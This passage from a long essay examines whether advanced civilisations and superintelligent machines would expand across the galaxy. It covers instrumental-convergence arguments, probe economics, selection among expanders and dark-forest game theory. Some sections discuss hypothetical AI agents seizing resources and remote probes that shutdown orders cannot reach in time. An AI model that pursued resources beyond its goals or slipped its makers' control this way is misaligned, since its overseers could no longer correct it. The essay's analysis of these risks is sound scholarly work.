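However, the theorems don't establish conversion. An agent takes "something" if it performs at least one action that yields a new resource, so mining a single asteroid with a single robot would qualify. The case for stripping a region bare comes from the Bit Universe example, where each region is a row of bits set to 0 or 1. The agent can burn a bit, which permanently destroys it and yields one unit of energy, or spend one unit to flip a bit. Its goal is to have as many 1s as possible in the regions it cares about.

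Suppose the agent is indifferent to a region of 100 bits, and the other regions contain at least 100 zeros. Every best plan then burns at least 99 of the 100 bits. But if the other regions contained only ten zeros and no burnt bits, ten units of energy would be enough to perfect them, and the agent would have no use for the remaining 90 bits. Whether it strips the region depends on how much energy it can use elsewhere.

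An agent with its own preferences about how the region is arranged is no safer for the inhabitants. It sets many of the bits to 1 and burns the rest, so inhabitants who preferred a particular mixture of 0s and 1s lose it. This is closer to intolerance than to indifferent harm, since the agent remakes the region because of how it is arranged.

The model assumes that the agent is nearly omniscient and values only the final state, so it has no preference for earlier results. Other agents are included only as parts of the environment whose responses the agent can predict. The agent trades with them when trade yields more than force. Benson-Tilsen and Soares use this point to answer writers who expect intelligent machines to become ethical because cooperation benefits them.

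### Whether it holds for agents in general

The philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow argues in *Instrumental Divergence* that agents won't necessarily pursue resources just because they would be useful. A billion dollars would help most people achieve their aims, yet most people don't try to become billionaires, because the attempt would take years and probably fail. Similarly, a second star system may be useful to almost anyone but not worth the effort of acquiring it.

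Gallow argues that calling the trouble negligible for a superintelligence assumes something about what it wants, because trouble counts against an action only to the extent that the agent wants to avoid it. The orthogonality thesis was supposed to rule out such assumptions.

Gallow then uses decision theory to test the thesis on an imagined superintelligent agent, Sia, whose desires we know nothing about. Gallow gives each complete way the world could turn out a number for how well it satisfies Sia, and treats these numbers as random and independent, with the same average for every world. Given any two actions, Sia is then equally likely to prefer either one. If she has three options, such as launching probes, staying at home and shutting down, each has at least a one-in-four chance of being her best choice.

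Some biases do appear with three or more options. If action *A* leads to outcome *i* with probability *P*ᵢ, and the random numbers follow a normal distribution, the spread in our estimate of the action's value is proportional to √(Σ*P*ᵢ²). The square root is 1 for an action with a certain outcome and 0.5 for one with four equally likely outcomes. An action with a wider spread is more likely to rank best or worst, so Sia is somewhat biased towards actions that leave less to chance. In one of Gallow's examples, the three actions have a 38, 33 and 29 per cent chance of being chosen. Gallow also finds biases towards preserving Sia's desires and towards actions that give her more choices later, but none towards survival or acquiring resources as such.

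Expansion probably gives an agent more choices later, but it also leaves a lot to chance, since nobody can foresee what billions of self-copying machines will do. Gallow, asked about a decision in which the biases might conflict, replied that he had no idea which would be stronger.

Much depends on the assumption that desires are random. Almost none of the desires in Gallow's space resemble the goals of any known creature. Two worlds that differ by one atom can satisfy Sia to completely unrelated degrees, so she typically doesn't want *more* of anything. *Instrumental convergence*, an entry in the online AI alignment reference work Arbital, instead defines the thesis by whether a strategy is best for most goals that have a short description. "As many diamonds as possible" is a short description, and goals of that kind do favour gathering resources. Gallow accepts that this assumption is the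 place to object, but asks critics to say which distribution of desires they would use instead.

The swarm hypothesis depends on the goals of evolved civilisations and the machines they build, and nobody knows how those goals are distributed. Evolution tends to produce creatures that want things they can have more of, such as food, offspring and territory, so assuming random desires probably understates how much civilisations would want resources. Gallow's argument works better against the claim that any intelligent mind would expand than against the claim that many civilisations would.

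Other philosophers have raised narrower problems. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, finds an "element of truth" in the convergence claim but thinks it may predict little, because one cannot always rank an agent's options by how much power they give. For instance, it is unclear whether a thousand thinly settled systems give a civilisation more power than one heavily fortified system with a very large computer. Thorstad, in *What power seeking theorems do not show*, discusses Benson-Tilsen and Soares's result and later attempts to prove that artificial agents are likely to seek power, and denies that such theorems establish this. *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence* points out that the argument needs an account of what it means to "promote" a goal, and finds the existing accounts inadequate. *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*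 argues that instrumental rationality does not require agents to keep their goals. This matters for a swarm because its copies would have to keep wanting to spread for millions of years.

### When the next star is worth taking

Even among agents that want resources, how far they expand depends on how much they value each addition. Launching a probe costs very little compared with what a star provides. Ivliev (2026), in *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter*, considers a 10-kilogram probe travelling at 0.01c. Its kinetic energy is

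½*mv*² = ½ × 10 × (3 × 10⁶)² ≈ 4.5 × 10¹³ joules.

A square kilometre of perfectly efficient solar collectors at the Earth's distance from the Sun would gather this much energy in about nine hours. A star like the Sun emits as much in roughly a tenth of a trillionth of a second. The figure leaves out the energy needed to build and stop the probe, but even if that made the total a billion times larger, the probe's descendants could gather it in a fraction of a second once they had surrounded the star with collectors.

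An agent whose utility grows in proportion to its resources should keep taking stars, however many it already has, because each new one adds as much utility as the first. It should do so even when success is very unlikely. A Sun-like star emits about 10⁴⁴ joules over its life, so a launch would on average gain more energy than it used even if only one probe in 10³⁰ succeeded.

Impatience can stop such an agent from expanding. Suppose the next star is ten light years away and the flight takes 1,000 years. If the agent values each year's energy 4 per cent less than the previous year's, the energy it gains is still worth over ten thousand times the energy spent on the launch. At 5 per cent, it is worth less than a third of the energy spent. In *That is not dead which can eternal lie*, Sandberg, Armstrong and Ćirković expect advanced civilisations to be far more patient than this, partly because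 they would face fewer dangers and could suspend themselves while they waited.

For other agents, utility levels off. If an agent's utility from *n* star systems is 100*n*/(*n* + 99), its home system is worth 1 and no number of systems is worth more than 100.

| Systems already held | Value of one more if utility is proportional | Value of one more if utility levels off |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.98 |
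| 100 | 1 | 0.25 |
| 1,000 | 1 | 0.0082 |
| 10,000 | 1 | 0.000097 |

If the only downside of launching probes is the resources they use, the second agent keeps expanding. Each new system yields far more resources than the agent used to get it, and having more is still slightly better for the agent.

The second agent stops if expansion has another kind of drawback, such as the risk that a distant copy will turn against it, or a dislike of harming whoever lives there. If this drawback amounts to 0.01 per new system on the same scale, the agent stops at 896 systems. If it is only 0.0001, the agent stops at 9,851, about one in ten million of the stars in a galaxy of 100 billion. The proportional agent takes every system in both cases. This is another form of Benson-Tilsen and Soares's last theorem. A small concern for others is enough to restrain an agent whose gains shrink, but not one whose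 gains stay large.

Distance can also make utility level off. Sandberg and colleagues observe that if value depends on contact, for example on knowledge shared across a whole civilisation, expanding far beyond a supercluster of galaxies adds little. A message would take 326 million years to cross a supercluster, and the expansion of the universe would eventually cut off the more distant colonies. If value instead lies in separate happy lives, distance doesn't reduce it.

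An agent with a modest goal may still have reason to expand. One of Arbital's examples is a superintelligence that only wants to keep a single button pressed. It may need very few resources to do this, but it can never be completely certain that nothing will interfere, so it could always use more guards, spare parts and knowledge of possible threats.

### Backups as insurance

Ivliev bases his case for expansion on this kind of uncertainty. A civilisation in one place can lose everything to a war, an engineered plague, a failure of its own AI or a nearby stellar explosion. Let *V* be the value it places on its survival and heritage, *p* the chance per billion years of a disaster that would destroy it without backups elsewhere, and *c* the cost of a backup programme as a share of its energy budget. Ivliev's condition for backups to be rational is

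*pV* > *c*.

Ivliev argues that almost any nonzero *p* is enough, since *c* is tiny for a civilisation with automated industry in space. He imagines launching one probe a year for 10,000 years, which would reach roughly every star system within 100 light years. At 1% of the speed of light, the launches would need an average of 1.4 megawatts, about the output of one large wind turbine.

The formula is incomplete because *V* and *c* need a common scale, and the benefit also depends on the chance that the backup works and escapes the disaster. If the disaster is a faulty AI, a backup that runs a copy of the same AI is little help. But launching takes so few resources that the conclusion still holds for a civilisation that cares about its long-term survival. The argument applies equally to agents whose utility levels off, so it covers more agents than the argument from resources.

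Protection against disaster, however, justifies only limited expansion. Suppose each site has an independent one-in-ten chance of destruction over some period. A civilisation with *n* sites loses them all with probability 0.1ⁿ, so one more site is worth 0.9 × 0.1ⁿ × *V*, where *V* is the value of avoiding total loss. If adding a site takes resources worth a trillionth of *V*, the civilisation should stop at 12. If each site's chance of destruction were one in two, it should stop at 39. It would have to replace the sites it lost, but it would have no reason to occupy or dismantle the galaxy.

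Ivliev's own scenario goes further because he adds other motives, such as observing living planets and keeping options open. Each successful probe would make two or three more from local material, producing between a million and a billion probes within a few million years. This is still very far from conversion, since a billion 10-kilogram probes would together weigh about as much as one asteroid 200 metres across.

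Ivliev expects this expansion to be quiet because a civilisation that expands to protect itself against disaster would not want to create one by releasing machines that copy themselves without limit. It would restrict the number of copies, inspect them, keep the power to shut them down and avoid inhabited worlds. He also assumes this control would last. But an order to shut down takes a century to reach a probe 100 light years away, and a probe that can build others already has most of what a swarm needs.

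A civilisation might instead turn inward and pursue ever denser computation, an idea known as the transcension hypothesis. Ivliev replies that it could still spare a tiny fraction of its energy for backups, unless it faced no risk at home or placed no value on its future. His argument requires only some civilisations to agree.

### Boredom and prestige

Banks based his argument against expansion on what intelligent machines would enjoy. He wrote that interest comes from the unknown, and that understanding is a process of moving from the unknown to the known. A universe made of identical copies would leave nothing to find out. Banks thought any "self-respecting AI" would find such a universe abhorrent. He also thought von Neumann machines frighten humans because humans partly share their obsessiveness.

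If the orthogonality thesis is true, this holds only for machines that want to understand things. Banks's AIs want to understand things because other AIs designed them to want experience and to find their own thoughts rewarding. A paperclip maker could be just as intelligent and never get bored, since it doesn't care whether its surroundings are interesting.

For curious machines, the argument is a stronger reason to avoid conversion than to avoid expansion. The Culture's AIs regard the galaxy as an inexhaustible playground, which gives them a reason to send explorers everywhere and leave what they find intact. But a machine that is just as curious about only one subject can have a reason to consume matter. The AI pioneer Marvin Minsky imagined a machine that used up the Earth to build supercomputers because it wanted to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a statement about prime numbers.

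Writing in the Russian science newspaper *Troitsky Variant* in May 2026, Sergey Popov offered a different reason for restraint. As Ivliev describes the argument, civilisations become too complex for their members to manage, so they hand large decisions to AI. A rational AI will then drop any plans for galactic expansion that rest mainly on prestige and romance.

Popov's argument depends on that condition. An AI that reasons well about how to achieve its makers' aims may cancel a grand crewed voyage but approve a fleet of small probes. If its makers value prestige for its own sake, it may find them a cheaper way to build an empire. Ivliev accepts that AI could remove the motive of prestige but denies that it would therefore stop all expansion, because what is rational depends on the goal.

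Boredom or the loss of prestige might keep many civilisations at home, but by Hart's argument neither can explain the missing aliens if even one civilisation is an exception.

### Waiting for a colder universe

The aestivation hypothesis explains how a civilisation with an unlimited appetite for computing could still be inactive today. To aestivate is to sleep through a hot season. Erasing one bit of information at temperature *T* costs at least

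*kT* ln 2

of energy, where *k* is Boltzmann's constant, so the same energy pays for more erasures in colder surroundings. The background radiation that fills space is now at about 3 degrees above absolute zero. It will cool as the universe expands, and after about 1.4 trillion years the temperature will level off near 3 × 10⁻³⁰ degrees. Sandberg and colleagues calculate that a civilisation that saved its energy until then could do up to 10³⁰ times as much computing with it. With perfect efficiency, the mass of the Earth would support more computing then than the whole observable universe would now.

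Waiting for the universe to cool may make expansion unnecessary for a civilisation whose utility levels off. Sandberg and colleagues say that many such civilisations might be content to wait at home, though they would be at risk if others were expanding. A civilisation that wants as much computing as possible would both expand and wait, because the gains multiply. By their estimates, one whose probes travelled at 0.99c could collect nearly 70,000 times as much mass as a single supercluster holds. It would have to start expanding before it went dormant, because the expansion of the universe will isolate our group of galaxies from the rest within roughly 100 billion years, long before the universe is cold enough to end the wait.

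Aestivation is a reason to expand early but delay conversion, though only for agents that are patient, well coordinated and interested in things that computing can provide. An agent that wants paperclips gains nothing from waiting for the universe to cool, unless the extra computing helps to make them.

The physics is also disputed. Ivliev notes that Charles Bennett, Robin Hanson and Jess Riedel have criticised the hypothesis on grounds of thermodynamics and opportunity cost. Waiting brings its full gain only if computers must shed their disorder into the background radiation. Sandberg and colleagues acknowledge that ordered systems, such as a supply of atoms with aligned spins, could absorb the disorder instead, though making them would normally take work. If nature already provides enough of them, a civilisation could compute as efficiently now as later.

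A civilisation that waits loses the energy that stars radiate in the meantime. Sandberg and colleagues estimate that a typical star radiates away less than 0.1 per cent of its mass during its life. That loss is negligible for a civilisation that can turn matter entirely into energy, but more serious for one limited to fusion, which releases only about 0.7 per cent of the mass of the hydrogen it uses.

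A sleeping civilisation would also need to protect what it had saved. Sandberg and colleagues suggest that it would leave automatic systems running to stop invaders and young civilisations from wasting its resources, perhaps by forbidding anyone to launch self-replicating probes. Young civilisations might survive for a very long time under these restrictions, but they would be living on matter that the sleeping civilisation intended to use.

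## Selection among expanding civilisations

Even if boredom, contentment or a wish to wait for a colder universe kept nearly every civilisation at home, the few that left would hold nearly all settled space. Those few may be quite unlike the typical civilisation, because traits that help a civilisation set out, travel fast and keep what it reaches will be more common among them. This selection argument does not depend on what most advanced minds want.

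### A few expanders are enough

Wright, Mullan and colleagues (2014), in *The Ĝ Infrared Search for Extraterrestrial Civilizations with Large Energy Supplies*, considered Hart's point about exceptions his most underappreciated argument. They named the error it exposes the "monocultural fallacy", which is taking an explanation that might be true of one culture of one species and applying it to every culture of every species in the galaxy's history. In Hart's example, which they quote, a lack of interest in travel might explain why the inhabitants of Vega III did not visit Earth in 600,000 BC, but not why their descendants stayed away a thousand years later, or why nobody came from Procyon IV. *Strategies and Advice for the Search for Extraterrestrial Intelligence* (2021) adds that many such explanations assign to all aliens a behaviour that is not even universal among humans.

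The fallacy also applies within a single species. Wright and colleagues point out that most Europeans before the fifteenth century had no wish to cross the Atlantic, but small groups crossed it anyway. Interstellar distances should divide a species further. Once a message takes longer than a lifetime to arrive, no government can coordinate or coerce its colonies, and the species becomes a loose collection of cultures with a common origin.

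A single launch by a small group could be enough to start an expansion. In *Capturing the cosmos*, Olson imagines a philosophy of staying at home that prevails for 1,000 years, then briefly falls out of favour, and in that time someone releases one self-replicating probe. The long-term result is the same as if the philosophy had never existed. If a ban has a one-in-a-million chance of failing in any given year, the chance that it fails within ten million years is 99.995 per cent. Olson concludes that even a group determined to keep the universe empty would have to expand, using something like Armstrong and Sandberg's police probes.

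This reasoning supports expansion but creates a difficulty for the swarm hypothesis, because a swarm that suppresses unfamiliar minds everywhere for millions of years is also a monoculture. If distance splits settlers into thousands of cultures, some will probably tolerate strangers. Defenders of the hypothesis need to explain why the swarm's copies would keep the same goals when human colonists would not. One possible reason is that machine memory can correct its own errors.

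The groups that launch may also be unusual from the start. In *Galactic Extremism*, Scharf (2019) suggests that expansion may never come from simple growth, but from threats to survival or from outlying groups that are more ruthless and more fixed on an idea than the rest of their species. Olson expects something similar on Earth because a launch brings no material return for millions of years. He thinks the people behind it will need a quasi-religious sense of purpose, and that secrecy and the need for certainty will push them towards becoming a cult. Both are guesses about psychology, and founders who wanted a backup for their civilisation would be much more cautious. But they give a reason to doubt that expanders would be representative of the civilisations they came from.

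### Hanson's race for the frontier

Selection could continue after launch. The economist Hanson (1998), in *Burning the Cosmic Commons*, modelled a wave of colonies that grow at "oases", such as stars, and then launch "seeds" towards new ones. The average number of seeds from each colony that survive the flight is

*G* = *R* / (*C* × *A*),

where *R* is the resources the colony has available at launch, *C* is the cost of one seed, and *A* is the number of seeds it must launch for one to survive. Waiting longer raises *R*, while flying further raises *A*. If *x* is the distance a seed flies and *T* is the time from one landing to the next, the leading edge moves at the highest value of *x*/*T* for which *G* is at least 1.

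At a stable leading edge, *G* is exactly 1, meaning that each colony produces one surviving successor. If colonies there could regularly produce two, some could launch slightly earlier or aim slightly further and still produce more than one. Their descendants would pull ahead and become the new leading edge. This continues until each colony uses everything it has to produce a single surviving successor, even if it launches a million seeds and loses 999,999 of them.

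Making seeds sturdier therefore greatly reduces the number needed. If the risk per light year is constant, doubling each seed's resistance reduces that number to its square root. A million seeds that are twice as resistant, or a thousand that are four times as resistant, would do as well as a trillion ordinary ones.

Most settled space eventually lies far behind the frontier, but in Hanson's model its settlers descend from those who raced to expand and keep their preferences. They hurry after the frontier and ignore any resource that takes too long to exploit. Hanson compares the result to a wildfire that burns the kindling and leaves the slow-burning trunks. Large regions would be quiet, full of unused starlight and gas, with the occasional untouched system like ours. Because such a race can leave most of the matter it passes unconverted, an intact solar system is weaker evidence that the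 galaxy is empty.

Hanson assumes that colonists' values vary or can change, that colonies are free to act on those values, and that the wave of colonisation travels far enough for selection to take effect. He also assumes that nobody enforces property rights in unclaimed systems, that the first seed to land keeps what it finds, and that technology has stopped improving. His model leaves out collisions with other waves and differences in the resources needed for defence.

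Selection also needs many generations. *Space races* notes that Hanson's colonists travel short distances and so reproduce many times, whereas settlement by long-range probes takes few generations. In Armstrong and Sandberg's design, probes fill a galaxy after two or three rounds of copying, which leaves little opportunity for faster variants to emerge and take over.

Coordination could prevent the race. Hanson (2008), in *Rapacious Hardscrapple Frontier*, says the mix of "personalities" among our descendants depends on how strongly they coordinate during a crucial era. If a civilisation gave all its probes the same unalterable rules before the first launch, there would be no differences for selection to act on until it met a rival from elsewhere.

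### What a difference in speed is worth

Suppose one civilisation's frontier moves 10 per cent more slowly than another's. If neither meets a rival, each fills a sphere whose volume grows with the cube of its radius. Since 0.9³ is 0.729, the slower civilisation covers about 73 per cent as much space in the same time.

The slower expander can do far worse if whoever arrives first keeps the territory. When both set out from the same planet at the same moment, the faster one arrives first everywhere and the slower one gets nothing. A head start helps the slower expander only within a limited distance. If the speeds are *v* and 0.9*v* and the slower expander leaves *t* years earlier, it is first to everything within a distance of 9*vt*. With *v* at half the speed of light, a head start of 1,000 years secures a sphere 4,500 light years in radius, and the faster expander takes everything beyond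 it. In Olson's example, which has a smaller gap in speed, probes at 51 per cent of the speed of light reach the nearest large galaxy about 100,000 years before probes at 50 per cent, so launching the slower probes a century or a millennium earlier makes no difference there.

Expanders that start far apart are in a different position. If they set out at the same time from points a distance *D* apart, the slower one is first to everything inside a sphere of radius

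0.9*D* / (1 − 0.9²) ≈ 4.7*D*.

The expansion of the universe also limits how far either civilisation can go. The table uses assumed limits of 4 billion light years for the faster expander and 3.6 billion for the slower one, both measured at today's scale.

| Distance between starting points | Slower expander's share of all the space the two settle |
|---|---|
| None | 0 |
| 10 million light years | 0.0002% |
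| 100 million light years | 0.17% |
| 1 billion light years | 31% |
| Too far apart to meet | 42% |

The last row is the original 73 per cent expressed as a share of the total. The other rows assume that probes can fly past occupied systems. If the faster expander had to go around its rival's territory, the slower one would keep somewhat more.

Speed therefore matters most among rivals from the same planet or neighbouring galaxies, and much less among civilisations that arose billions of light years apart. If expanders are rare, the fiercest competition will be between factions of one civilisation, which also have the best chance of agreeing on rules before anyone launches.

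### Racing first and spending later

Hanson's colonists waste so much because they never stop racing. A civilisation with other aims could race just as hard and turn to those aims once the race was over.

A civilisation that wants to fill space with happy lives might expand almost as fast as a neighbour that wants only to spread. Both need probes with fuel, shielding, machinery, an AI to run the project and a huge library of star maps and designs. Instructions to create happy lives later might add a billionth to the stored data. Since data is a small part of the probe, they might slow it by only a trillionth. After 10 billion light years, the probe would be a hundredth of a light year behind its rival. Chance differences in dust or in the spacing of stars would matter far more.

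In an infinite static universe, even this handicap would eventually be decisive, but the expansion of our universe limits the distance over which civilisations can compete. The incentive to use resources for speed also falls as the unclaimed galaxies run out. A colony in one of the last galaxies has nowhere further to send probes, so it can keep nearly all the resources it finds.

This strategy requires extraordinary patience, which is easier to build into a machine than to teach a person. The instructions must survive repeated copying, and settled systems must take few resources to defend. If a rival can seize these systems at any time, their owners may have to keep devoting resources to weapons long after the frontier has passed.

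If these requirements hold, the race determines how colonists behave at the frontier but not what they ultimately value. We can then infer little from selection for speed about whether most of space will end up supporting many kinds of mind or only one.

### Whether fast growers last

Selection might also work against rapid expanders, if they tend to destroy themselves. Haqq-Misra and Baum (2009), in *The Sustainability Solution to the Fermi Paradox*, propose that exponential growth may be unsustainable for intelligent civilisations. Fast growers would exhaust their resources and then slow down or collapse, while slow growers would last but would not have reached us yet. The absence of visible aliens would then be evidence only against civilisations that sustain exponential growth across the galaxy.

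Haqq-Misra and Baum draw their evidence from humans. Some populations have collapsed after depleting their resources, while others, such as the !Kung San of the Kalahari, have not grown exponentially, and the growth of the world's population is slowing. But they concede that the limit to growth may lie beyond the planetary scale, so that a civilisation could grow safely until it had filled its solar system.

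Exponential growth cannot continue for ever, even in space. If there are 100 stars within 20 light years, as Hart assumed, a frontier moving at the speed of light reaches about 0.0125*t*³ stars after *t* years. A civilisation that began with one star and needed 1 per cent more stars each year would run out of reachable stars in about 1,800 years. Wright and colleagues discuss a version of this argument by Colin McInnes, who called it the "light cage limit" and thought it would lead to either collapse or a deliberate halt.

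Wright and colleagues reply that reaching a limit may only slow growth. Colonies light years apart do not share an economy, so if one collapses, the others need not. They also distinguish population growth from the spread of settlements. Colony ships could never carry enough people to relieve overcrowding, so a civilisation with a stable population might still launch them for some other reason.

They support this with a deliberately pessimistic model. Ships travel at 30 kilometres per second, each colony launches one every 10,000 years, no ship can go further than about 33 light years, and technology never improves. Settlers still fill the galaxy in at most 100 million to a billion years, because stars drift past one another and carry the colonies to new neighbours.

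*The Grass of the Universe* (2024) argues that, if the sustainability solution is right, any viable alien community will tend towards a steady-state or shrinking economy. This would explain why we see no aliens only if every such community also refrained from sending ships, and assuming that they all would is the monocultural fallacy. The sustainability argument gives better grounds for expecting long-lived expanding civilisations to use resources with restraint. They could occupy many star systems and convert little of what they found there.

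Carl Sagan and William Newman applied a similar argument to aggression, in a passage Hanson quotes. They thought violent civilisations would not long survive the invention of apocalyptic weapons, so those that lasted long enough to settle the galaxy would be the least inclined to "aggressive galactic imperialism". But surviving such weapons requires only peace among those who hold them, and a society at peace with itself can still be merciless to outsiders. The danger of self-destruction also shrinks once a civilisation has spread to other worlds.

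### Spreading by attraction

An expanding civilisation can gain members by persuading the people it meets as well as by settling empty systems. Heath reads Banks's Culture as the winner of this kind of competition for members. He argues that cultures spread in the past largely because they supported effective institutions, as Roman and Han Chinese culture did. Once technology solves the practical problems of running a society, he says, cultures compete only on their capacity to reproduce themselves.

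Heath illustrates the difference with the Chinese fleets that reached Africa in the fifteenth century, found nothing of interest and went home. Europeans, by contrast, brought priests, who stayed because they saw souls to save. In Banks's novels, Contact, the branch of the Culture that deals with other civilisations, plays this missionary role. It intervenes in less advanced societies so that the side sharing the Culture's values wins. Its agents believe they are doing good, and the work gives purpose to lives that otherwise lack it. Heath argues that, to an outsider, the Culture is turning every society it meets into a copy of itself. He compares it to the Borg of *Star Trek*, who assimilate others by force.

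Banks's novels illustrate how a culture could spread without anyone wanting uniformity. Its members might enjoy helping others, and if their help makes other societies more like theirs, the habit of helping spreads too, and those societies are gradually absorbed. The novels are not evidence that attraction beats conquest, because Banks decided who won his fictional wars.

One reader of Heath's essay objected that liberal societies have few children, so groups that rejected the Culture would eventually outnumber it. Another replied that this would happen only if those groups' children kept their parents' beliefs. The outcome depends on both the birth rate and the share of children who stay, since a group with twice as many children as parents still shrinks if more than half of those children leave.

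### When selection would favour hostility

Fast probes and attractive cultures can both spread without violence, so selection will favour hostility only if hostility brings some advantage of its own.

Sparing inhabited worlds need not slow an expanding civilisation much. If one target system in a thousand is inhabited, and probes detect the inhabitants only on arrival and then shut down, each colony must send 0.1 per cent more probes to compensate. A colony whose resources grow by 3 per cent a year can build the extra probes by waiting another 12 days. If generations of colonies are 1,000 years apart, this delay slows the frontier by one part in 30,000. The civilisation would still end up with about 48 per cent of the territory if it competed with an equally capable rival that started in the Andromeda galaxy, 2.5 million light years away, and did not spare inhabited worlds.

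Avoiding inhabited systems would slow expansion more if such systems were common, or if they held something that sped up expansion and was scarce elsewhere. Selection would then favour expanders that took the systems or what they held, harming the inhabitants out of indifference.

Selection would favour aggression more directly if civilisations gained more by capturing occupied systems than by settling empty ones. Hanson's model rules this out by assuming that whoever reaches a system first keeps it. Wright and colleagues doubt that a fleet of machines sent to destroy life could succeed across a galaxy, since distant colonies would have millions of years to advance before it arrived. Distance would not protect colonies in this way if technology reaches a ceiling, as Hanson assumes, or if the machines improve on the way. It also would not protect a young civilisation that has no colonies.

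The race can also give a reason to attack a rival before it launches. Since a slightly faster latecomer can take nearly everything, Olson warns that a group that has launched its probes has an incentive to prevent all later launches, in the worst case by destroying everyone left on Earth. An expander that finds a young civilisation faces a milder version of the same problem. If suppression takes few resources and works reliably, expanders that use it will lose less territory to later rivals. However, confinement would work as well as killing, and minds that could never launch anything would pose no such risk.

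Selection for hostility also requires that expanders differ in how hostile they are and that their descendants stay similarly hostile. If every expander were equally hostile, or if each colony chose its policy independently of its parent civilisation, competition could not make hostility more common.

Intolerance proper is the hardest motive to obtain from selection, because attacking harmless minds uses resources and gains nothing. It could still succeed as a shortcut. Suppose that a fraction *q* of unfamiliar civilisations will become dangerous rivals, each causing a loss *L* if left alone. Let *a* be the cost of destroying one civilisation and *i* the cost of finding out reliably whether it is dangerous, including the risk that it launches while under observation. Attacking everyone beats ignoring everyone if *qL* is greater than *a*. It beats investigating first only if

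*i* > (1 − *q*)*a*.

If one civilisation in a hundred is dangerous, indiscriminate attack is the better policy only if the expected loss from investigating is more than 99 per cent of the expected loss from attacking. That is unlikely for an old expanding civilisation with a probe already watching a planet that has no spacecraft. It is more plausible between two civilisations of similar strength, where taking time to learn about the other could be fatal.

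## Game theory of contact between strangers

Two civilisations of similar strength that have just found each other might both attack out of fear, even if neither wants the other's resources or objects to its being different. Game theory, the study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, can show when such fear would justify an attack and whether it matters that the other side is unfamiliar.

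Fear of rivals could also make a civilisation expand before it has met anyone. Stuart Armstrong, quoted by Oxford University, says "Pre-emption is perhaps the best reason for expansion". He imagines a faction that wants to settle the universe because it feels oppressed at home or is committed to expansion as a cause, and argues that the central civilisation could best stop it by expanding first. Anders Sandberg adds that if aliens wanted to turn the universe into parking lots, other species might want to prevent it, so even a species with no wish to own the universe could have good reason to spread.

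Pre-emption of this kind means occupying places before a rival does, which an expander can do without attacking anyone. It gives even civilisations that need few resources a reason to expand. It also encourages further pre-emption, because a civilisation that expands as a precaution looks, from a distance, much like one that wants everything. But it gives a reason to act against other minds only if they live in places the expander wants to secure or could launch a rival expansion.

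### The dark forest argument

The best-known argument for attacking strangers comes from Liu Cixin's novel *The Dark Forest* (2008), in which a character compares the universe to a forest full of silent, armed hunters. Its premises are roughly these:

1. Every civilisation puts its own survival first.
2. Civilisations keep growing, but the amount of matter in the universe does not.
3. Civilisations light years apart cannot establish each other's intentions, or what the other believes about theirs. Liu calls this a chain of suspicion.
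4. Technology can advance in sudden leaps, so a weak civilisation may soon become a dangerous one.
5. Destroying another civilisation is cheap and reliable, and does not give away the attacker's position.

The conclusion is that a civilisation should hide, and should destroy any other that it finds.

The wish to survive does little to support attacking first, since it is an equally good reason to avoid fights. Scarcity eventually gives civilisations something to fight over, but the argument would work without it, because a frightened neighbour is dangerous even if it is content with its own star. The conclusion depends mainly on the last three premises. The chain of suspicion sustains fear, sudden leaps in technology make it risky to wait, and cheap, anonymous weapons make it easy to act on the fear. If any of these premises is false, it may be better to watch, talk or stay quiet than to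 attack.

In *The Dark Forest Rule* (2015), Chao Yu rejected the premise that a civilisation can strike safely and anonymously. Yu compared Liu's forest to Thomas Hobbes's "state of nature", in which people have no government to protect them, and proposed a revised rule: stay hidden to avoid unknown risks. *First Attack, Final Offensive* (Dam, 2026) quotes the reasoning behind this rule: more advanced civilisations might notice the attack, and a hunter who shoots a child in the forest may find other hunters looking for him. Yu concluded that a civilisation that discovers another should reduce contact and not try to eliminate it.

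Living things have been changing the Earth's atmosphere for more than two billion years, so an older civilisation with large enough telescopes could have found this planet long before anyone here could try to conceal it. Earth's survival is some evidence against nearby civilisations that attack every planet with life, but a selection effect weakens this evidence, because nobody would be here to notice if Earth had been destroyed.

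### When a first strike pays

Suppose a civilisation has found another and must decide whether to destroy it. Let *p* be the chance that the other side would otherwise destroy it, *L* the size of that loss, *C* the expected cost of striking and *G* the gain from coexistence. Striking gives −*C*. Waiting gives −*pL* + (1 − *p*)*G* on average. Striking is therefore better if

*pL* > *C* + (1 − *p*)*G*,

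which is the same as

*p* > (*C* + *G*) / (*L* + *G*).

With *L* at 100, *C* at 5 and *G* at 10, the threshold is 15/110, or about 0.14. If expected retaliation raises *C* to 40, the threshold rises to about 0.45. *C* would reach 40 if launching the strike took 5 and the strike had a 35 per cent chance of failing and provoking a fatal reply (5 + 0.35 × 100).

Unfamiliarity is not a separate term in this calculation, so a familiar rival with the same values of *p*, *C* and *G* would be just as worth attacking. Unfamiliarity can change those values, but not always in favour of attack. Unknown weapons make a stranger more dangerous both to leave alone and to attack, and not knowing what it intends is no evidence that it intends harm. Unfamiliarity most clearly favours attack by reducing *G*, because civilisations that cannot understand each other have less to gain from coexistence. If *G* falls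 to zero and *C* is 5, the threshold drops from 0.14 to 0.05. Kwan Hong Tan's 2026 model of the dark forest, which Dam describes, uses this simpler threshold, *C*/*D*, with no term for the benefits of peace.

Distance makes striking less useful, because a strike prevents only the attacks that the target has not yet launched. If the target is 100 light years away, the attacker sees it as it was a century ago, and the strike takes at least another century to arrive. If striking removes only half of the danger, the threshold rises to 0.25 when *C* is 5 and to 0.83 when *C* is 40.

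Fear can also spread. Suppose that one civilisation in ten attacks everyone it finds, so that *p*, the chance that a stranger attacks, starts at 0.1. If all the others attack only when *p* is above 0.14, they stay peaceful. But suppose another tenth are more nervous and attack when *p* is above 0.08. They now have reason to strike, which raises *p* to 0.2, and then everyone else has reason to strike too. Political scientists call this a Hobbesian trap. If the threat of retaliation kept the majority's threshold at 0.45, they would still have no reason to strike.

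Karim Jebari and Niklas Olsson-Yaouzis applied a two-player game of the Cold War to first contact in 2018. Dam reports that war is the "risk-dominant" outcome of that game. This means roughly that attacking is the better choice for a player who thinks the other is as likely to attack as not. In the example above, attacking passes this test whenever *C* is less than 45, even if retaliation would be substantial. But even odds only express ignorance, and a civilisation with any evidence about its neighbours should use that instead. Jebari and Olsson-Yaouzis said that it might be premature to conclude that humans ought to strike first.

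### Witnesses nobody has seen

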